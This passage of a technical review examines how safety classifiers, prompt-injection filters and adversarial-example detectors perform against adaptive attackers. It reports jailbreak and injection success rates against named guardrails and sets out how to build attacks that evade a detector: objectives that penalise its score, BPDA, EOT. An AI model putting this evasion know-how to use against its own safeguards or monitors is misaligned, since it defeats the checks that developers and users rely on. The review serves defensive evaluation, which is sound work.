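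A threshold that works on one collection of prompts may fail on another. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a probe with an AUC of 0.933 and a threshold meant to block 1% of general instructions blocked 26% of the harmless prompts in a safety benchmark. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) found that harmless updates to the protected model also changed a probe's false-positive rate, while its AUC barely moved. Monitoring only the AUC would miss most of these failures, but measuring the false-positive rate on a trusted set of harmless prompts detected most of them. Resetting the threshold on such prompts brought the average false-positive rate back to within about 4% of its target.

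Labels are another weak point. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), a language model labels the data, and the evaluation excludes unlabeled passages. If those passages are the ambiguous ones, the measured accuracy will be too high.

### Single messages and whole conversations

An attacker can spread a request over several messages, none of which looks harmful on its own. A filter that scores the whole conversation has more evidence, much as CUSUM has more evidence than a detector without memory, but the additional harmless text can dilute the signal. If a filter instead scores each message separately, with a false-positive rate of 1% per message, about 18% of harmless 20-message conversations would trigger at least one alarm.

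Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem (2026), in *Conf-Guard*, compared filters with thresholds set so that each halted 5% of harmless conversations. The table shows the share of attacks in which the user still saw at least one harmful answer. Language models wrote the attacks in two of the datasets, and people wrote those in the third.

| Filter | What it scores | Attacks by Gemini | Attacks by GPT | Attacks by people |
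|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Latest exchange | 22.6% | 22.1% | 40.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Whole conversation | 60.6% | 42.8% | 37.2% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety | Whole conversation | 51.4% | 45.7% | 41.9% |
| WildGuard | Latest exchange | 23.6% | 5.8% | 34.9% |
| Conf-Guard | Mainly latest exchange | 10.1% | 3.8% | 19.8% |

Giving Llama Guard the earlier messages made it much worse on the machine-written attacks and slightly better on the human ones. It did worse with the history on five of the paper's six datasets. One likely reason is that these filters could also use the model's answer. Even a gradual attack succeeds only when the model gives a harmful answer, and a filter can often recognise that answer without the history.

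Conf-Guard adds a second score to an existing classifier, based on how far the latest message or answer lies from a collection of harmless ones. It sets the threshold from recorded attacks. To halt at least 90% of attacks in time, a defender with 99 recorded attacks picks the least strict threshold that halts 90 of them in time. The guarantee holds on average for any classifier if new attacks come from the same source as the recorded ones. An adaptive attacker breaks that condition. Zhang and colleagues tested a milder change, using strategies missing from the recorded attacks, and the promised rate held in most cases but not all. The guarantee also doesn't limit false alarms, since a filter that halted every conversation would satisfy it.

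A filter designed for conversations can make better use of the history. The filter in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) first condenses each message into a short numerical summary. A second network then compares the summaries and returns to the detailed text where needed. On 14,038 conversations, the filter had an F1 of 0.94, which was 0.07 higher than that of Claude Opus 4.7, a large general-purpose model, and its false-positive rate was half as high. The difference between this filter's results and Llama Guard's suggests that the history helps only if the filter can pick out the relevant parts.

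The training data for the probe that Kramár and colleagues chose included conversations, but the probe still missed 26% of attacks that developed over several messages and flagged 11% of harmless conversations about cybersecurity. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model used as a filter, missed 14% of those attacks and flagged 20% of the harmless conversations.

Context also matters within a single exchange, because an answer can look harmless when a filter checks it without the question. Cunningham and colleagues compared systems that filter prompts and answers separately with systems that score each answer together with what came before it. Paid testers tried to defeat each system. In the table, a high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

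| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 |
| One filter for the exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 |
| Two-stage filter for the exchange | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 |
| Final system, with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 |

The rates look very different, but the counts are small. At the rate for separate filters, 198,000 attempts would produce about four vulnerabilities, and one or none would occur by chance about 12% of the time. The three systems that use context had a combined 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts. An advantage that large would occur by chance about one time in twenty. The evidence therefore favours using context but does not show which of the three systems is best. The testers' questions and rewards also changed between systems.

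### Adaptive evaluations

Most of these detection rates come from recorded attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had mostly reported success rates near zero.

Four of the defences were filters trained to detect prompt injection. The next table gives results for an AI agent that used Gemini 2.5 Pro to carry out office tasks. The fixed attack was a standard one not adapted to the filter, while the adaptive attack could use the filter's score.

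| Filter | User tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds | Median attempts to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

PIGuard appeared perfect against the fixed attack but failed against most adaptive ones. It was still the strongest of the four, but the agent completed only about half as many tasks with it. PromptGuard stopped very few attacks, though it barely interfered with the agent's work.

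The underlying model can matter more than the filter. With GPT-5 Mini, the adaptive attack succeeded 75% of the time both without a filter and with PromptGuard, and 81% of the time with Protect AI. PIGuard reduced the success rate to 49% and Model Armor to 56%. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger search would also defeat GPT-5 Mini in most cases. People did better than the automated search, which succeeded on 69% of 29 combinations of task, model and defence. At least one participant in a public competition succeeded on each of the 29.

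Later work supports the general result. The probe in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* blocked 89 of 100 plainly worded harmful prompts and none of 300 adaptive ones. The highest suspicion score among the 300 was well below the threshold, so lowering the threshold slightly would not have caught any of them.

Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their probes do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, and cite Nasr and colleagues on how hard that is. Their chosen probe missed 42% of the attacks in a set named for adaptive red teaming. A language model had reworded each of those requests only once, without feedback from the probe, so an attacker with feedback might do better. Google nevertheless used the findings to deploy probes in Gemini, where they take little extra compute and stop simpler attacks.

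Cunningham and colleagues offer the strongest evidence that filters can make attacks require a lot of effort. Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak, one that gets detailed answers to all eight questions. According to a footnote, experts outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for the earlier two-stage version, using automated tools and substantial effort.

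In February 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported that an automated attack had found universal jailbreaks against both Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and the prompt filter for OpenAI's GPT-5. In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the institute's testers took about six hours to get hacking advice from the newest ChatGPT. According to Computer Weekly's summary of the institute's findings, testers could bypass every system they examined, but finding a universal jailbreak now took several hours instead of minutes.

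Anthropic writes that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences. In *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, it says it is using a universal jailbreak found by government testers to improve its filters. UK AISI's red-team lead, in the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, describes working with OpenAI and Anthropic to fix several attacks. These fixes help against known attacks, but measuring how well a repaired filter resists new ones requires a new adaptive test.

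One defence did withstand an adaptive attacker in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), which tested nine configurations with more than 20,000 attacks. It used ordinary program code to check each answer before the user received it, and it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The result does not carry over to jailbreaks, because the defender knew exactly which secrets to protect and there is no such fixed list of dangerous advice.

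An imperfect filter can still expose an attacker who needs many attempts. At a false-positive rate of 0.05%, an ordinary user would trigger an alarm about once every 2,000 messages, so several alarms from one account within a day would be strong evidence of an attack. Jain and colleagues suggested using perplexity filters to identify malicious users instead of rejecting single prompts. The method is weaker against attackers who spread their attempts over many accounts, and it fails against those who can test their attacks on their own copy of the system.

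## How to test a detector against an attacker who knows it

Adaptive attacks have defeated detectors of altered speech, harmful prompts and perturbed time series. The methods for building these attacks come mainly from image research, where many detectors looked strong until somebody attacked them directly.

### The record

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors of adversarial images, taken from seven papers, against three attackers: one who ignored the detector, one who knew it completely, and one who knew its design but not its trained parameters. Six of the ten detectors did much worse than reported even against the attacker who ignored them. The attacker with full knowledge evaded all ten. Five detectors added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images such as handwritten digits.

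One of the ten detectors reads the inner layers of the target network. It caught 99% of attacks made with FGSM and another simple method. Against a stronger attack that was still not designed to evade it, the best version caught 81% but also flagged 28% of clean images. Another detector seemed to work on handwritten digits only because the border pixels of those images are almost always black and ordinary attacks change them. On photographs, the statistic it uses did not differ between clean and attacked images.

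Researchers then began to test their own defences adaptively. Tramèr and colleagues estimated that almost no defences were tested this way in 2017, a third were in 2018, and nearly all were by 2020. Yet in their 2020 study they circumvented all thirteen defences they examined, using only known techniques. Many of the papers that proposed these defences had reused an adaptive attack designed for an earlier defence without adjusting it to the new one.

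A few defences appeared to withstand attack in evaluations from 2025 and 2026, though none of the twelve language-model defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked did. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) found one defence that held up under adaptive attack and another that was easy to bypass. Rojas (2025), in *Unsupervised adversarial attack detection via student–teacher-based anomaly detection*, compared a new detector with established ones on four image collections. Every detector failed on two of them, and only the new one held up on the other two. But the detector's own designer ran that attack, and the claims for most of the defences broken in 2020 had also rested on their designers' own attacks. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), no current defence combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness.

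### The procedure

A test against an adaptive attacker has seven steps:

1. State what the attacker wants, knows, can change and can observe.
2. Set the detector's threshold on clean data.
3. Count an attack as successful only if it fools the target model and passes the detector.
4. Write an attack objective for this particular detector.
5. Run several different attacks until more steps stop helping.
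6. Check that the attacks succeed where they have to.
7. Report the worst result over all the attacks, at several perturbation sizes.

Following these steps rules out only known mistakes. Carlini and colleagues, whose checklist covers most of the steps, warn that a completely ineffective defence could satisfy every item on it.

### What the attacker can see and change

For a sequence model, the description of the attacker has to specify which readings the attacker can see and change at each point in time. Someone editing a stored recording of 500 readings can see all of them and use the 400th to decide how to change the 10th. Someone tampering with a live sensor sees only the readings so far and can't go back to change earlier ones. PGD on a complete recording uses gradients from later steps, so it simulates the first kind of attacker. If it fails when run properly, a live attacker would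 fail too, but if it succeeds, a live attacker might still fail. A test of the live case has to compute each change from the readings so far and a forecast of later ones.

It also matters whether the attacker sees the detector's score, only its alarms, or nothing. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), the attacker plants visible instructions in web pages to mislead an AI agent. The attacker sees the defence's explanations or full responses and refines the attack separately for each page and each defence.

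Under Kerckhoffs' principle, a defender may keep a secret from the attacker if the secret can be replaced. Carlini and colleagues add that the attacker must not be able to work out the secret by querying the system. A speech detector meets both conditions if it cuts each recording at a new random point, but not if it always uses the same secret point, because an attacker could find that point by submitting test recordings.

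### Fixing the threshold and defining success

The defender should set the threshold on clean data that was not used to train or test the detector. Vashagh and Razavi-Far reserved 15% of their training images for this purpose. On the test images, the false-positive rate averaged between 5.1% and 5.6% on the three datasets, close to the intended 5%. A defender who adjusts the threshold after seeing the attacks uses information they would not have in practice.

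The test also needs clean inputs. *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (2025) re-examined a well-known detector whose original test set contained only attacked images. A detector that flagged every image would have scored perfectly on that set.

To succeed, an attack has to fool the target model and evade the detector on the same input. *A Few Large Shifts* distinguishes joint success, which requires both, from conditional evasion, the share of model-fooling attacks that the detector misses. If an attack fools the model on 50 of 100 inputs and the detector misses 40 of those 50, conditional evasion is 80% but joint success is 40%. When a paper reports only conditional evasion, readers can't tell how often the attack failed to fool the model.

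In a running system, an attack can succeed even if the detector catches it, because the alarm may come after the agent has taken the harmful action, such as sending an email. The web-agent benchmark counts an attack as successful only if the agent takes the harmful action before the first alarm.

### Adapting the objective to the detector

The simplest adaptive attack increases

L(f(x′), y) − α·s(x′),

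where s is the detector's suspicion score and α, as in the concealed time-series attacks, is the weight on hiding. With α too small, the attack fools the model but raises the alarm. With α too large, it passes the detector but leaves the model's answer unchanged. Rojas tried twelve values of α between 0 and 10 and reported the highest joint success rate.

A good objective rises only when the attack gets closer to succeeding. The formula above can also rise when the attack lowers a score that is already well below the threshold. Carlini and Wagner avoided this with a penalty of the form max(s(x′) − m, 0), where m is the median score of clean inputs. Once the attacked input's score falls to that median, the penalty is zero and the search can focus on the target model.

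The attacker's choice of objective can decide whether a detector looks robust. One of the ten detectors runs the network many times with randomly chosen units switched off and raises an alarm if the answers disagree. It still caught 60% of the images from Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack. That attack used the detector's score, which is computed from the network's output probabilities. These vary over several orders of magnitude, so no single weight could balance fooling the network against evading the detector. Carlini and Wagner then dropped the score and searched for an image that several fixed copies of the network, each with different units switched off, would all misclassify in the same way. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

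If a detector has random parts, the attacker averages over many random draws, as in expectation over transformation (EOT). Carlini and colleagues advise testing the attack with the randomness fixed first. If it still fails, the attack itself is faulty. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* attributes the relative strength of one defence to its randomness, which makes adaptive attacks harder to train. But the defence might also look strong because the attack averaged over too few draws.

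Some detectors contain a step with no useful gradient, such as rounding. A tiny change to a reading usually leaves the rounded value unchanged, so the gradient is zero and gives the attacker no direction. Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) computes the output with the real rounding but computes the gradient as if the rounding were absent. This works because rounding changes each value only slightly. *A Few Large Shifts* applied BPDA to a step in its own detector that compares raw scores with those of clean inputs. Under the resulting attack, the detector alone had a robust accuracy (the share of inputs handled correctly under attack) of only 21% to 23%, at a false-positive rate of 5%.

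### Enough steps and different attacks

An attack has converged when doubling the number of steps no longer raises its success rate. Carlini and colleagues write that white-box attacks on images usually converge in 100 to 1,000 steps, though one case needed a million. They think few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000. Rojas describes PGD with 20 steps and no random restarts, so the two apparent successes in that thesis need retesting with a longer attack before anyone relies on them.

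Testing with several attacks helps only if the attacks differ. Vashagh and Razavi-Far used PGD attacks that limit the largest change to any pixel value to train a second network to check the classifier's answers. They tested it with PGD and two related attacks under the same limit, and with one attack that limits the Euclidean distance instead. All four targeted both the detector and the classifier. The table shows the share of attacks that passed the detector among those that fooled the classifier. The last column compares the greatest total energy that the two limits allow, assuming the standard image sizes.

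| Dataset | Three attacks with a limit on the largest change | Attack with a limit on distance | Energy allowed by the distance limit, relative to the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 57%, 58%, 57% | 96% | 3.0 times |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 57%, 57%, 56% | 95% | 3.0 times |
| STL-10 (larger photographs) | 51%, 51%, 51% | 38% | 0.3 times |

The three related attacks gave almost the same result, so the second and third added little information. The fourth revealed a weakness on two datasets, but it had a larger budget there, because a limit on each pixel value allows more total energy in a larger image, while the distance limit was the same for all images. The difference between the datasets may therefore come partly from image size, not only from the kind of attack. A test with matched energy would separate the two explanations.

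### Checks on the attack

When an attack fails, either the detector is strong or the attack is weak. Several checks can reveal a weak attack.

An attack with no limit on the perturbation must always succeed, because the attacker could replace the input with a clean one that has a different correct answer and passes the detector. Tramèr and colleagues doubted a speech detector because such an attack did not always succeed against it, and they later broke the detector.

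The joint success rate also must not fall as the perturbation budget grows, since an attacker with a budget of 0.2 can still use any perturbation allowed under a budget of 0.1. Non-adaptive attacks often break this rule because they use the whole budget, so a larger budget makes them easier to detect. If an adaptive attack breaks it, the search is using larger perturbations than it should.

Other checks compare attacks with each other. An attack that takes many small steps should do better than one that takes a single large step, and an attack that uses gradients should do better than one that only queries the model or adds random noise. If the method expected to be weaker does better, the gradients are probably misleading. *A Few Large Shifts* ran SimBA, which needs no gradients, as such a check. But that attack used only the classifier's output, so it could not reveal misleading gradients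 in the detector.

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, proposed a more direct check: plant adversarial examples in the model and see whether the attack finds them. For each clean input x, the tester:

1. draws random points well inside the attacker's budget around x, and others exactly at its edge;
2. keeps the target network but replaces its last layer with a new one, trained to tell the inner points from the edge points;
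3. runs the original attack on the modified network, starting from x.

The new network classifies x as an inner point, so every edge point is a successful adversarial example. An adequate attack must find one.

Detectors need two versions of this check. In the regular test, the tester keeps only edge points that the detector accepts, which guarantees that an undetected adversarial example exists. However, the detector may rarely raise an alarm on this artificial task, so an attack that ignores the detector could still pass. The inverted test therefore keeps only edge points that the detector flags and reverses the detector's decision. The attack must now find an input that both changes the answer and sets off the alarm, which is hard to do by accident. To pass, an attack must succeed at least 95% of the time on each test.

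Eleven of thirteen published evaluations failed. One of them was for a detector that uses the network's earlier layers. The attack in that evaluation scored 26% on the regular test and 63% on the inverted one, and Zimmermann and colleagues found that it did not account for the detector at all. Their new attack, which also imitated the internal features of a clean image, scored 99% and reduced the defence's accuracy from the reported 99% to below 12%.

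The other two evaluations passed the test although they were also flawed. One started a sound attack from the wrong label, an error the test cannot detect. For the other, the test was too easy, because random search alone found a planted example more than 75% of the time. Testers should therefore also report how often random search succeeds. For a sequence model, the planted examples must also obey the attacker's other limits, such as not changing any reading from before the attack began.

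### Detection against size, and the worst case over attacks

A detection rate at one perturbation budget is a poor guide to the rate at other budgets. A curve of joint success against perturbation size shows where the detector stops working. An attack with no size limit should succeed 100% of the time, so the useful measurement is how much distortion it needs. The table gives the average Euclidean distance that Carlini and Wagner needed with and without some of the detectors.

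| What the detector uses | Images | Distance without it | Distance with it | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A second network trained on attacked images | Digits | 2.05 | 2.31 | 13% |
| The network's inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 | 34% |
| Disagreement when units are switched off | Digits | 2.05 | 3.68 | 80% |
| Similarity to training images in the last hidden layer | Digits | 2.05 | 3.81 | 86% |

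People could begin to notice the perturbations in the last two rows. On CIFAR-10, the detector in the last row did not work even against attacks that weren't designed to evade it.

Averaging a detector's results over several attacks understates the danger, since an attacker can pick whichever attack works on a given input. *MEAD* (Granese, Picot and colleagues, 2022) counts an input as detected only if the detector flags every attack on it that fooled the target model. Suppose two attacks each fool the model on the same ten inputs, and each evades the detector on two of them, with no overlap. The detection rate is 80% for each attack but 60% by the MEAD rule.

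Granese and colleagues applied the rule to five image detectors. One of them, feature squeezing, simplifies the image and checks whether the model's answer changes. The next table gives its results on CIFAR-10 for attacks that limit the sum of all pixel changes.

| What the attack maximises | AUC | Clean images flagged when it catches 95% of attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The usual loss | 0.93 | 25% |
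| The model's uncertainty | 0.74 | 68% |
| Worst case over four objectives (MEAD) | 0.75 | 65% |

A test with only the usual loss would have missed the problem. The worst case looks slightly better than the second row because each row counts only the inputs on which at least one of its attacks fooled the model, so the rows cover different inputs. Averaged over the types of size limit, the five detectors had AUCs between 0.53 and 0.72 on CIFAR-10. None of the attackers knew about the detectors, so even these figures are upper bounds.

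The MEAD score also falls as the tester adds attacks, so a comparison between detectors is fair only if it uses the same attacks for each. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) tests a defence against attackers who query a model, and similarly reports the result of the more successful of two adaptive attacks as its main finding, though two attacks are few for estimating a worst case.

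### How many alarms are real

A detector can catch most attacks even though almost all of its alarms are false. Suppose one input in 10,000 is an attack, and a detector catches 90% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate. A million inputs then contain 100 attacks. The detector catches 90 of them and raises 9,999 false alarms, so only about 0.9% of its alarms are real.

For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.009%. To be 95% confident that the true rate is that low, the tester would need about 33,000 independent clean inputs, even if the detector raised no false alarms on them.

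As with prompt filters, checking a sequence in many windows raises the chance of a false alarm. At a 1% false-positive rate per window, 100 independent clean windows have a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, chance of producing at least one. To keep the rate for the whole sequence at 1%, the rate per window must be about 0.01%. Overlapping windows are not independent, so this formula usually overstates their combined rate. It is safer to measure that rate by running the detector on complete clean sequences and counting how many it flags. For a system that runs continuously, the equivalent measure is the average time between false alarms.

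### What robust detection would imply

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2022) proved that detecting an attack is closely linked to classifying the attacked input correctly, although detection seems easier because a detector only has to reject the input.

Let f be a classifier with a detector attached. For each input, f returns either a label or ⊥, which means it rejects the input. On a clean input x with correct label y, f is robust at distance ε if f(x) = y and f returns either y or ⊥ for every input within distance ε of x.

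From f, one can build a classifier g that never rejects anything. Given an input x̂, which an attacker may have altered, g works as follows:

1. If f(x̂) is a label, return it.
2. If f(x̂) = ⊥, search the inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for some x′ that f does not reject, and return f(x′).
3. If there is no such x′, return a random label.

The claim is that if f is robust on x at distance ε, then g correctly classifies every x̂ within ε/2 of x.

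- Suppose f(x̂) is a label. Since x̂ is within ε of x, that label can only be y, and g returns it.
- Suppose f(x̂) = ⊥. The search cannot come up empty, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and f does not reject x. For whichever x′ the search finds, the triangle inequality gives d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε. So f(x′) is either y or ⊥, and it is not ⊥. Therefore g returns y.

This holds for every input on which f is robust, so g is correct under attack at half the distance at least as often as f is robust at the full distance. The same argument appears in the theory of error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

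The classifier g is impractical because the search in step 2 is intractable for a neural network. It is still useful for judging claims about detectors, because it needs no training data beyond what f used. Tramèr knows of no way to make classifiers more robust just by spending more computation on each input, and the evidence suggests that the limit is training data. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images but far less on new ones. A claim about a detector is therefore suspect if it implies a far more robust classifier than anyone has built.

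Tramèr applied this check to 14 published image detectors. One of them, on CIFAR-10, missed up to 19% of adaptive attacks within a distance of 4 and rejected up to 20% of clean images, while its classifier got 5% of clean images wrong. Even if these errors all fell on different images, the system would handle 56% correctly. The proof would then imply a classifier with 56% accuracy against attacks within a distance of 2, where the best known classifier reached 10%. The detector's paper also claimed good detection on handwritten digits at a distance larger than the average gap between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit, which would let an attacker replace one with the other.

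The claims for 12 of the 14 detectors implied a better classifier than any in existence. That does not prove the claims false, but most of the 12 had been tested only against fixed attacks, and later work broke several of them. A detector can also pass this check without being robust. The noise-based detector of Roth and colleagues was one of the two that passed, and an adaptive attack later reduced its detection rate to zero.

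Results for defences with mathematical guarantees closely match the theory. On CIFAR-10, a detector with such a guarantee handled 37% of images correctly for changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value, and a classifier with one handled 39% correctly for changes of up to half that size.

### Where the proof stops working

The proof relies on the triangle inequality, which means that the distance from a to c is never greater than the distance from a to b plus the distance from b to c. This holds when distance is measured as the largest change to any reading or as the square root of the change's total energy. It also holds for edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. If three edits turn a into b and four turn b into c, then seven are enough to turn a into c. A detector robust to ten edits therefore gives a classifier robust to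 five. But a detector robust to only one edit implies nothing new, because edits are whole numbers and half of one rounds down to zero.

Dynamic time warping does not satisfy the triangle inequality. Consider three series:

- a = 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0
- b = 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0
- c = 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0

Warping can match all five ones in a with the single one in b, so the distance between a and b is 0. The single one in b has to match a zero in c, so the distance between b and c is 1. Each of the five ones in a has to match a zero in c, so the distance between a and c is √5, or about 2.24. This is more than the total distance of 1 from a to c through b.

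Now let a be the clean input, b the attacked one and ε = 2. Since b is within ε/2 of a, and c is within ε/2 of b, the search in step 2 may return c. But c is more than 2 away from a, so a detector that is robust at distance 2 can give c any label, and the classifier g could be wrong. Tramèr's proof therefore doesn't apply to time warping, though robust detection may still be hard there. Tramèr points out the same gap for image patches, whose size is usually measured as the number of neighbouring pixels that the attacker changes.

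Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust at ε, though an inefficient one. The proof needs a point halfway between any two inputs. Such a point exists under the usual image distances, but not between texts that are an odd number of edits apart.

### Weaker attackers

Few real attackers have the detector's code, unlimited queries and unlimited time, so a test against a weaker attacker can be useful if that attacker is realistic and the paper describes the limits. Carlini and colleagues agree that a defence meant for security should be designed against some real attacker, and that a fair attack must stay within the defence's stated limits. However, they do not accept the assumption that the attacker is unaware of the detector.

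Keeping the detector's parameters secret may protect it very little. Carlini and Wagner trained two copies of the inner-layer detector on different halves of the data and built perturbations to evade one copy. On images of digits, the perturbations fooled the other copy 84% of the time, or 98% with 28% more distortion.

A limit on the attacker's queries can affect the result of a test. The detector in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) looks for the series of similar queries that black-box attacks usually need. An adaptive attack called OARS still succeeded, but only by adding a lot of noise. The paper argues that any other adaptive attack would need a similar amount, but testing one attack cannot show this.

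Time limits are specific to live sequences. If a sensor reports every 10 milliseconds, an attacker can hardly run 1,000 gradient steps between readings. But an attacker with a copy of the system can prepare a perturbation in advance that works on many different recordings, so a real-time test should include prepared perturbations. In a comparable case in the web-agent benchmark, the attacker reuses pages built against another agent, without querying the target. A limit on total computation is harder to justify. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence is not truly secure if a cluster of ordinary processors can break it in a day.

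A detector that makes attacks take more effort can be worth having, provided that nothing more is claimed for it. The claim should specify the attack, the attacker's access and the added effort, and treat that effort as an upper bound. Carlini and Wagner considered all but one of the ten detectors completely broken. The exception switches off random units, and evading it on CIFAR-10 took about five times as much distortion, although the changes were still invisible to people.
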